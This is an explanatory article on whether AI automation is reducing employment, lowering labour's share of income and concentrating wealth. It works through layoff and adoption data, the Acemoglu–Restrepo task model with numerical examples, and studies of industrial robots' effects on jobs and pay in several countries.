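# Is AI automation reducing employment and concentrating wealth? The evidence from layoffs, hiring, the labour share and wealth data

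## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs is about whether software that can write, program and analyse is reducing the need for human workers, and whether the gains are going mainly to company owners. It continues a much older argument about labour-saving automation, the use of machines or software to produce the same output with less human work. The current round began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Since then, companies have blamed AI for about 208,000 layoffs, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Over the same period, labour's share of US income has fallen to a record low.

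People often treat four claims about AI as one: that it causes layoffs, lowers employment, lowers labour's share of income, and concentrates wealth. Each has its own measure, and any one can be true while the others are false.

### One firm, four outcomes

Take an invented company that processes insurance claims. It has 100 employees, each of whom costs $60,000 a year in pay and benefits. Its production brings in $10 million of income a year, of which the staff receive $6 million and the owners $4 million, so labour's share is 60%. The founder holds three quarters of the shares, and investors value the whole company at $40 million. It now buys software that reads claim forms. (Leave aside taxes and the price of the software.)

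The company might dismiss ten clerks and hire ten engineers on the same pay. The clerks have lost their jobs to AI, but the company still employs as many people and spends as much on wages.

The firm might instead dismiss nobody and leave ten posts empty as clerks quit or retire. Employment would then fall by a tenth without any layoffs. If the firm spent the saved pay on raises for the remaining ninety clerks, labour's share would stay at 60%.

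If the firm instead keeps all 100 people on their old pay and uses the software to handle more claims, income from production might rise to $12 million. Labour's share would then fall to 50%, although nobody would have lost a job or taken a pay cut. Wealth would probably become more concentrated, because the founder owns the firm. If a teachers' pension fund owned it, the extra profit would benefit thousands of households of middling wealth.

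Finally, nothing might change in the office, but investors expecting AI to raise future profits might bid the company's value up to $80 million. The founder would be $30 million richer, and the other three measures would not change.

Evidence from a single firm also cannot establish what happens to the whole economy. The ten clerks may find work elsewhere, or the firm may grow by taking customers from a rival that then shrinks.

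### The terms and the data behind them

Automation usually takes over individual tasks within a job. A claims clerk reads forms, phones customers, checks policies and negotiates with repair shops, and software may take over only the reading. The share of clerks' work that software can do doesn't by itself determine how many clerks the firm will need.

A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons. It is one kind of separation, which means any end of a job, including quitting and retiring. The US government estimates hires and separations every month from a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, hires minus separations gives the net change in employment. Employment can therefore fall because dismissals rise or because hiring slows, and a hiring slowdown does not appear in the layoff figures.

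The official category of "layoffs and discharges" is broader than the everyday meaning of "layoffs" because it includes people fired for cause and seasonal workers let go at the end of the season. The Bureau sorts separations by type, not by the technology or business decision behind them. Figures for AI-attributed layoffs come from private tallies of company announcements. These layoffs are job cuts for which the employer publicly named AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused them.

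A second official survey goes to households. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, one hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to make a person employed. To count as unemployed, a person without work must be available for it and must have actively looked in the past four weeks, unless they are on temporary layoff and expect a recall. Two rates follow:

- Unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
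- Employment rate = employed ÷ civilian population aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes

The unemployment rate and the employment rate can respond differently to the same layoff. A laid-off illustrator who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed but still lowers the employment rate. If the illustrator picks up a few hours of delivery work, they count as employed in both rates. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) points out that the household survey is also too small to track narrow groups such as programmers in their early twenties. For those groups, researchers use payroll companies' records.

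The labour share is the part of the income from production that workers receive as wages and benefits. Government statisticians calculate it from the national accounts. Most of the remaining income goes to owners of capital. Income is measured over a period, such as a year, while wealth, or net worth, is what a household owns minus what it owes on a given day. Wealth concentration is the share of all household net worth that the richest groups, such as the top 1%, hold. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes estimates of it, and some economists build their own from tax records.

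Most studies of AI and employment rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. The score does not measure job losses, and it does not always predict who uses AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which summarises a survey of nearly 14,000 US workers, reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% that exposure scores predict. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, about double the prediction. Across occupations, some exposure scores explain roughly half of the variation in use, so they are adequate for sorting large groups but are poor evidence about any particular job.

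All four claims are about cause, so testing them means estimating what would have happened without AI. Researchers usually do this by comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. These comparisons mislead if the groups differ in some other respect, for example if companies over-hired during the pandemic in the occupations now exposed to AI. Chandar describes a cleaner test, in which an AI company would offer discounted subscriptions to firms at random and researchers would then track employment at firms that did and did not get the offer. Because only chance would separate the two groups, a lasting gap in employment would be hard to attribute to anything but AI.

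### What AI does at work, and how many businesses use it

Generative AI now helps with many desk tasks. In the survey behind the Equitable Growth article, about 61% of workers whose jobs involve reading documents for technical information use AI to do it. The shares are similar for preparing research reports and slightly lower for analysing data. No respondents reported using it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

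Experiments show that AI can help workers substantially. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, and a trial in which programmers with a code-suggestion tool finished tasks 56% faster. It also describes a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the less skilled earned lower revenues and profits with an AI adviser than without one, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their business. Several of these trials tested tools much weaker than those now on sale, and all of them measured performance at particular work, which is not enough to determine how many people an employer will want afterwards.

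Goldman Sachs, citing the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, put the share of US establishments using AI at 25.0% in late 2026. Other surveys give figures two or three times as high, mostly because they count different things.

Part of the apparent growth in AI use comes from a change in survey wording. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which added uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts that measured use went from about 10% of firms to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so treating the two series as one overstates the growth. Use did rise while the broader wording was in place, from around 30% of firms with at least 250 employees in February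 2026 to around 40% in October. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order, and the form now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Weighting affects the measured rate of AI use even more. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a two-person bakery and a national bank as one firm each. Firms with 250 or more employees, which are the most likely to use AI, make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Weighting firms by their number of employees therefore gives a higher rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies both methods to the same set of answers and reports 18% when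 firms count equally and 32% when they are weighted by employment.

The remaining differences come from who is sampled. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives samples far more large firms, and Allen suspects that executives may also feel some pressure to report AI use. The payments company Ramp bases its index on what its own customers buy. Those customers are disproportionately technology firms, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

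| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI, each counted once | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% | Equitable Growth |
| Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | Sept 2026 | over 50% | FRED Blog |
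| Workforce at firms whose executives report AI use | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Allen advises using the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use it, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many people have access to it at work.

These shares don't measure how much work AI does. Generative AI accounted for 6.3% of US work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of hours, according to the tracker reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms use AI and that the executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If these numbers are roughly right, a large effect on total employment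 by mid-2026 would be surprising, though a large effect in a few heavily exposed occupations would not.

### Where economists stand

Goldman Sachs's economists think job losses are under way. Lichtenberg reports that their model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026, and that they see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. At that pace, the drag would total about 130,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of US payroll employment. They also estimate that construction work linked to data centres has run 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022, so they are claiming losses in particular industries, not a net loss across the economy. The most alarming claims are forecasts, such as the prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 20%. Present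 employment data cannot refute such a forecast.

Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal judge in the Stanford review that AI's effect on total employment has probably been small so far. They point out that since 2022 unemployment has risen about as much among the workers least exposed to AI as among those most exposed. The economist Alex Tabarrok sums up the same view as "So Far, So Good". These two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Goldman's monthly figure is small relative to the whole workforce.

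Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, accepts that the overall effect is small but argues that it is real for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Payroll records that Chandar studied with two colleagues show falling employment in this group, and Chandar concluded in October 2025 that AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring. Chandar concedes that the study was not an experiment, so the strength of its evidence depends on how convincing its checks against other explanations are.

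The Brookings analysis calls even claims of harm to particular groups premature, partly because exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, and partly because the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. Chandar and Brookings draw on much the same studies but disagree about how much a pattern should change anyone's beliefs without experimental evidence. Better data on when individual firms adopted AI could narrow that disagreement.

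All of these positions are about jobs. There is much less to disagree over in the other half of the popular claim, that AI is concentrating wealth. Chandar's list of open questions includes "we need more data on how AI will affect incomes and wealth".

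## How can automation lower employment or labour's share of income?

Most economists who study automation use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo of Yale University have developed over the past decade. The model treats production as a collection of tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which requires design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, shipping and advertising.

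Firms do each task with either labour or capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and reads ten claim forms an hour, each form costs $3 to read, and software that reads one for $2 will replace the clerk at that task. Automation happens when capital becomes able to do a task that only people could do before, and does it for less.

In the task model, automation can harm workers because machines can take over some people's work. Economists used to model new technology mainly as something that made workers or machines more productive at everything they did. In those models better machines raise everybody's wages, so the assumptions ruled out harm to workers.

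### The labour share and the average wage

The simplest version of the model assumes that each task receives a fixed fraction of total spending, whatever it costs to do. Let *a* be the fraction that goes to tasks done by capital, *Y* the economy's output and *L* the number of workers. Then:

- Labour share = 1 − *a*
- Average wage = (1 − *a*) × *Y* ÷ *L*

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year, in the same proportions as the invented insurance company. With *a* at 0.40, workers receive 60% of output, or $60,000 each. Software then takes over tasks that account for 4% of spending, which raises *a* to 0.44 and lowers labour's share to 56%.

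If output stayed at $10 million, the average wage would fall to $56,000. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks. But automation also lowers costs, which raises output and therefore demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. For the average wage to rise above its original $60,000, output has to grow by more than 7.1% (0.60 ÷ 0.56 − 1). Growth of 3% would leave the average wage at $57,680, and growth of 10% would raise it to $61,600. Labour's share is 56% in both cases, so pay can rise even when labour's share falls.

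### "So-so" automation

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. Suppose ten clerks cost a firm $600,000 a year. Replacing all ten with software saves the firm only $20,000 a year if the software costs $580,000, but $540,000 if it costs $60,000. The larger saving is enough for a large price cut, which would leave customers with money to spend on other people's work.

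Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, coined the term "so-so" for technologies that displace workers but save little. Savings tend to be small where people were already good at the task, or where the machine is only just good enough to undercut them. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for wages than excellent AI if both take over the same tasks. (Excellent AI would probably take over more of them.)

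How far wages can fall also depends on the supply of capital. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) includes a version of the model with a fixed stock of capital, in which automation reduces employment and the labour share and may also reduce wages. In the 2025 version, investors supply as many machines as firms want at a constant cost, and automation always raises the average wage. That result also requires competition in every market and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under these conditions, owners of capital cannot keep the savings from automation, which go into wages instead.

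The two results are consistent once the cost of the machines is counted. In the extreme case, the new software costs exactly as much as the people it replaces. Output then grows by 7.1% in the long run, from $10 million to about $10.71 million, but the whole increase pays for the additional capital and the average wage stays at $60,000. If the software is any cheaper than the people, the average wage rises, though only slightly if the difference is small. This guarantee of higher wages doesn't cover the years before the new capital is in place. It also fails if savers demand a higher return before they will finance more machines, in which case part of the gain goes to people who already own wealth.

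Some groups can lose even when average pay rises. Suppose clerks earn $2 million of the $6 million wage bill and all the newly automated tasks were theirs. Their share of output drops from 20% to 16%, so output would have to grow by 25% to restore their pay. Everyone else's pay rises in proportion to output. This assumes that clerks can't find any other kind of work. If they can, they compete for jobs as receptionists or sales assistants, which shifts part of their loss to people whose own tasks haven't been automated. Acemoglu and colleagues call these "ripple effects" and show that they never make the indirectly affected group lose more than the group whose tasks were automated.

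### From lower pay to fewer jobs

In the basic task model, wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, so weaker demand for labour lowers pay rather than causing unemployment. Economists have to add further assumptions for the model to predict a fall in employment.

Employment can fall because some people stop working when pay falls, an effect that *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) includes in its model. It can also fall when minimum wages, contracts or custom keep pay from falling. In the example where output grows by 3%, workers' share comes to $5.77 million. If pay stays at $60,000, that sum covers about 96 jobs instead of 100, and the loss would be somewhat larger after accounting for the missing workers' output. The same technology can therefore lower pay in one country and employment in another. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar argument about France, where a high minimum wage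 and a rigid pay structure limited wage inequality while the gap in employment rates between more and less educated workers grew.

### New tasks

If automation were the only force, *a* would keep rising and labour's share would fall towards zero. The reinstatement effect counteracts automation when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which raises demand for labour. Advances in X-ray equipment created the radiologist's job, and smartphones with satellite positioning created work for ride-share drivers. In the example, if new tasks brought *a* back down from 0.44 to 0.42, labour's share would rise from 56% to 58%.

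New tasks of this kind raise both wages and the labour share in the model. If they arrive fast enough to make up for the tasks lost to automation, the economy can grow indefinitely with a stable labour share, but nothing in the model ensures that they will. Capital can also perform new tasks from the start, which is more likely if AI can learn them as quickly as people can.

### Demand for what one occupation produces

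The whole-economy formula cannot show what happens to translators or programmers in particular. For a single occupation, the main question is how much more customers will buy when the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets this out in two lines. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage and *D*(*p*) the quantity that customers buy at price *p*:

- Price: *p* = *w* ÷ *A*
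- Employment: *L* = *D*(*p*) ÷ *A*

When *A* rises, each unit takes less work, which lowers employment, *L*, but the price also falls and customers buy more, which raises it. Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20%. The price falls to 1 ÷ 1.2 of its old level, a cut of 16.7%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 9.5%, less than output per worker, so employment falls by about 9%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 31% and employment grows by about 9.5%.

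These figures assume that labour is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on all the savings. Relaxing either assumption makes the result worse for workers:

| Case (output per worker up 20%, wage unchanged) | Price | Employment, elasticity 0.5 | Employment, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost, all savings passed on | −16.7% | −8.7% | +9.5% |
| Labour is 60% of costs, all savings passed on | −10.0% | −12.2% | −2.4% |
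| Labour is the only cost, half the savings passed on | −8.3% | −13.0% | −5.1% |

When labour is only 60% of costs, the elasticity of demand must exceed about 1.7 for employment to grow. Labour's share of the industry's income also falls, from 100% to 91%, if firms keep half the savings as profit.

The elasticity of demand for a product changes over time. Bessen explains this by the different values people put on different uses of the product. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy a second set and eventually curtains, after which further price cuts make little difference. His rough estimates for the United States show the elasticity falling from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton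 textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew, though the same kind of technical progress later reduced it.

How AI affects employment in an occupation therefore depends partly on how much unmet demand there is for the occupation's work. If many people who need legal advice cannot afford it, cheaper advice could mean more work for lawyers. But few households would want more tax returns prepared if the price halved. These examples are illustrative and not based on measured elasticities. Even if employment falls in one occupation, total employment may not, because customers who save on tax preparation will spend the money on something else.

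All this applies only while people remain part of production. If AI does the whole job, demand for the product no longer creates demand for the worker. Bessen found that this was rare in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected AI to automate jobs only partially for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many things people do. AI has improved greatly since then, so his forecast deserves less weight than the historical count.

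### Cheaper machines and the elasticity of substitution

Labour's share can also change when machines do their existing tasks more cheaply, without taking over new ones. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

Suppose again that labour's share is 60%, and that capital becomes 20% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.5, firms use about 40% more capital per worker. This increase outweighs the lower price, so spending on capital rises relative to wages and labour's share falls to about 57%. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only 12% more capital per worker, and labour's share rises to about 63%. If it is exactly 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel out, which is why the labour share in the simple formula depends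 only on *a*.

Economists disagree about whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above or below 1. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a well-known estimate above 1, by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, with one below 1, by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Much of the gap arises because Karabarbounis and Neiman assumed that technical improvements were unrelated to changes in the price of capital, while Oberfield and Raval did not. Even if economists agreed on a figure, it would be of limited use for judging how easily AI in particular replaces labour, because "capital" in such estimates covers too many kinds of equipment.

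Restrepo shows that technology can lower labour's share even if the elasticity is below 1. The elasticity describes how firms respond to prices, whereas automation changes which tasks capital can do. In the task model, a firm that automates ends up with a lower labour share whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1.5.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to determine. With a single industry, as in the formula above, automation always lowers labour's share. With many firms and industries, it also raises wages in general and shifts business between firms, and the overall labour share depends on which firms gain customers. If customers move to firms that spend an unusually large part of their income on wages, the overall share might not fall, even if labour's share falls at every firm that automates.

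### Replacing a worker's tasks or making the worker more productive

Whether AI replaces workers or "augments" them matters, but it doesn't settle what happens to jobs or pay. Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of a better hammer, which makes carpenters more productive at work they already do. No machine takes over a task, and in the simple version of the model labour's share does not change. But carpenters now supply more carpentry, so its price falls, and if demand is inelastic their pay falls too. Most of the benefit then goes to other people. The same mechanism reduced employment in Bessen's model, but here it reduces pay. Technology that creates new tasks also works alongside people but raises their wages, so Acemoglu and colleagues object to calling everything that helps people work "augmenting".

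Automating part of a job can also benefit the person who does it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's tasks depend on one another, so that doing one badly spoils the rest. It is one of the O-ring models, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a consultant spends four hours a day analysing data and four advising clients. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together, so the day is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If software takes over the analysis at the same quality, the consultant can advise clients for all eight hours, and the value doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. Even if the software's analysis were only half as good, the day's work would still be worth 2 × 8 = 16. The example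 overstates the gain, because twice the time rarely gives twice the quality, but concentrating on fewer tasks does increase the value of the work.

The gain disappears when workers have no tasks left to concentrate on. Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk for this reason, and also because firms can save more by automating them. A $10 million system that automates the last task in a job lets the firm stop paying for the whole job. The same system is worth much less if the worker has to stay on for nineteen other tasks. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants score higher on AI exposure. A reader commenting on the essay infers that workers in complex jobs may become steadily more valuable until firms can automate the last few tasks, and then lose their jobs all at once.

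*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from AI depend on both the number of tasks exposed to AI and their order in a workflow. A firm can hand over three consecutive steps together, but if the steps are scattered, a person has to do the work in between.

The effect on employment and pay also depends on whether AI takes over a job's expert tasks or its routine ones, according to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe. If AI takes over the tasks that require expertise, more people can do the job, which lowers its pay but may increase employment. If it takes over the routine tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. An exposure score that counts both kinds of task equally cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

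### What the theory leaves open

The task model makes one fairly firm prediction, that firms that automate will pay a smaller share of their income to workers. Its predictions for employment, and for the average wage in the short run, depend on quantities that have to be estimated from data, including how many tasks AI takes over, how much it saves on each, and how much more customers buy when prices fall. The supply of new tasks is the hardest to estimate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic study that systematically predicts which new occupations will appear, though many estimate which existing ones AI could affect. This imbalance will tend to make the outlook for jobs seem worse than the theory warrants.

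Restrepo expects employment to grow at firms that automate, but warns that this growth is weak evidence about total employment, since these firms may be taking customers from rivals. Offshoring, like automation, can lower labour's share, so a fall in the share is not enough to identify software as the cause. If a company moves phone assembly from the United States to Vietnam, the effect on American assembly workers is the same as if robots had taken over the work, and in the model the two changes have identical effects on pay and the labour share.

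The theory is also weak on timing. Most versions compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this leaves out the transition, when displaced workers may be unemployed, lack the skills for the jobs on offer, or have to move to find one. The speed of automation also affects the labour share. In some of the growth models they review, the share can stay stable as AI takes over more jobs, provided this happens slowly enough for investment in new capital to keep up, and the share collapses only if AI can eventually do every job.

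## Did earlier waves of automation cost jobs and pay?

Whether automation lowers employment depends on quantities that can't be worked out from theory alone, so economists have tried to measure them by studying earlier machines. Most of this research is about industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, surveys robot suppliers every year, so researchers have robot counts by country and industry but no equivalent data for software. The federation defines a robot as a machine that runs without a human operator and that a firm can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, which excludes looms and elevators.

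### Robots in American towns

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no robot counts for each area, so they estimated its exposure to robots from its industries. For example, if carmakers across the country add 20 robots per thousand workers, a town where car plants provide 10% of the jobs has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a town where they provide 1% has an exposure of 0.2. They did this for 19 industries and checked whether employment and wages did worse in the more exposed areas.

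A declining industry might cut staff and buy robots at the same time, which would make the robots look like the cause of the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced this risk by basing their measure on how fast the same industries added robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

The US stock of robots grew by about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area with that average increase, the employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77% compared with an area that had no exposure to robots, a loss of about six jobs per robot. This includes jobs lost in shops, building firms and personal services, which had fewer customers when factory workers lost pay.

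These local losses overstate the national effect, because cheaper cars and higher profits also benefit people in towns without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to allow for this, and estimated that the national employment rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. In a workforce of about 130 million, the job losses come to a little over 400,000, while total US employment grew by more than 20 million over the same period. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions.

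Employment and wages in the exposed areas were not falling behind between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, so it is less likely that these places were simply in long-term decline. The results also hold after allowing for Chinese imports. A bigger concern is that the method could mistake other problems in car-making areas for an effect of robots, because the car industry used 38% of all robots and its share of local jobs explains about two thirds of the variation in exposure between areas. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they estimated car-industry robots and other robots separately.

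### Results from other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007 and reached a more positive conclusion. According to IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, their own summary of the study, robots raised productivity and wages and had no clear effect on total employment. Robots did reduce the hours of low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers.

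Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reran the analysis in *Robots at Work?* and found that most of these results came from comparing manufacturing with industries that hardly use robots, such as education and farming. Graetz and Michaels had ranked industries by the growth of their robot use, so the gap between the 5th percentile and the median counted as much as the gap between the median and the 95th, although the second gap was almost 90 times as large in actual robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, the effects on productivity, prices, wages and the mix of skills became small and statistically insignificant. The productivity gain returned once they allowed for the age and sex of the workforce, but the wage effect turned negative. The original study is therefore weak evidence that robots raise wages.

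Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method used in the American study to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs, but employment outside manufacturing, especially in business services, rose by about two jobs per robot. The estimated effect on total employment was close to zero, with a margin of error from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of about two and a half. Some net loss is therefore possible, but less than the six jobs per robot that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in American towns.

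Few established German factory workers lost their jobs to robots. Their employers tended to move them to new and often better-paid tasks in the same plant, where they stayed longer than they otherwise would have. The plants instead hired fewer young people, and those they would have hired started their careers in services or went to university. Labour institutions may explain part of the difference from the United States, since Dauth and colleagues found that the manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions.

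### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American result, because firms that buy robots usually end up with more employees. But this can happen while the industry as a whole loses jobs. Imagine two furniture factories, each with 100 workers making 100 tables a week. One buys robots that raise its output per worker by 25%, cuts its price and wins customers from the other. If it now sells 140 tables, it needs 112 workers. Its rival sells 60 tables and needs only 60 workers. The factory with robots has grown by 12%, but the two together employ 172 people instead of 200. (If lower prices led people to buy more tables in total, the loss would be smaller.)

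*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found this pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but those were mostly large firms that together employed 20% of the manufacturing workforce. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka) reports similar results for Spain, where robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% within four years. A VoxEU summary of the Spanish study, also titled *Robots and firms*, reports the losses at competitors. Two newer studies, *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) on the Netherlands and *Robots and Work* on American factories, also find growth at the firms that adopt robots and job losses at others.

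| Country and years | Employment at firms or plants with robots | Employment at others | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2015 | +10.9% (hours worked) | −2.5% for each 10-point rise in robot adoption by competitors | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| Spain, 1990–2016 | +10% | −10% when robot users' share of industry sales goes from zero to half | *Robots and firms*; VoxEU |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | +4% | Lower when competitors adopt robots | Acemoglu and colleagues |
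| United States, 2010–2022 | +15% | Lower, leaving the industry total about the same | *Robots and Work* |

In the French study, growth at the firms with robots raised industry employment by 0.7%, while losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. That total leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. The American plant study found that gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so a net loss within the industry is not inevitable.

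Firms that buy robots may also have been growing anyway. A factory with plenty of orders may hire more people and buy more machines at the same time, and a simple comparison would make it look as if the machines led to the hiring. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, found signs of this in Dutch data covering most of the private sector. Employment at firms that automated grew about 2% a year faster than at firms that did not. But when the same firms made a large investment in automation, their employment growth slowed, and in some cases employment fell. Bessen and colleagues also cite work on French firms by Alessandra Bonfiglioli and others, in which employment at firms with robots falls after accounting for growing demand.

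### What happened to the workers

Bessen and colleagues followed individual Dutch employees between 2000 and 2016 to find out whether existing employees kept their jobs after their firms automated, which headcount alone can't show. Dutch firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation, including robots, self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. This spending comes in bursts, so the researchers counted an automation event when a firm's spending, relative to its other costs, reached at least three times its usual level. This happened at 10,422 of 35,567 firms.

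Bessen and colleagues studied employees who had worked at one of these firms for at least three years before it automated. They compared these employees with others on similar pay in the same sector, whose firms automated at least five years later. Because both groups worked for firms that automated at some point, the comparison avoids much of the problem with growing firms.

Employees left gradually. By the fifth year, they were leaving at an annual rate of 12.5% at automating firms and 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the five years, employees of automating firms spent about 13 more days without work and lost earnings equal to 10% of one year's pay, or about €4,000. The final version of the study, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), gives the earnings loss as 9%. Unemployment benefits and other payments replaced about 15% of the lost income. Daily pay barely changed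 for those who had work, so the loss came almost entirely from time without a job. The loss was larger for older workers and at smaller firms. Some people retired early. Spending on computers had no such effect.

The average of €4,000 includes everyone who kept their job, so the people automation pushed out must have lost much more. But the Dutch records do not include occupations, so they cannot show whether the people who left were the ones whose tasks machines had taken over.

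Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs do much worse. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who had been with their employer for at least three years. Those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Mass layoffs also reduce later wages in the Netherlands, so generous Dutch institutions don't fully explain why automation had a milder effect there. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues point out that automation is more gradual and displaces far fewer people. Someone who leaves a firm during a slow adjustment probably faces less competition for the next job than someone who leaves along with hundreds of colleagues.

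In Germany, robots had almost no effect on factory workers' average earnings. Workers who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to move to another plant or leave manufacturing earned much less and did not easily recover.

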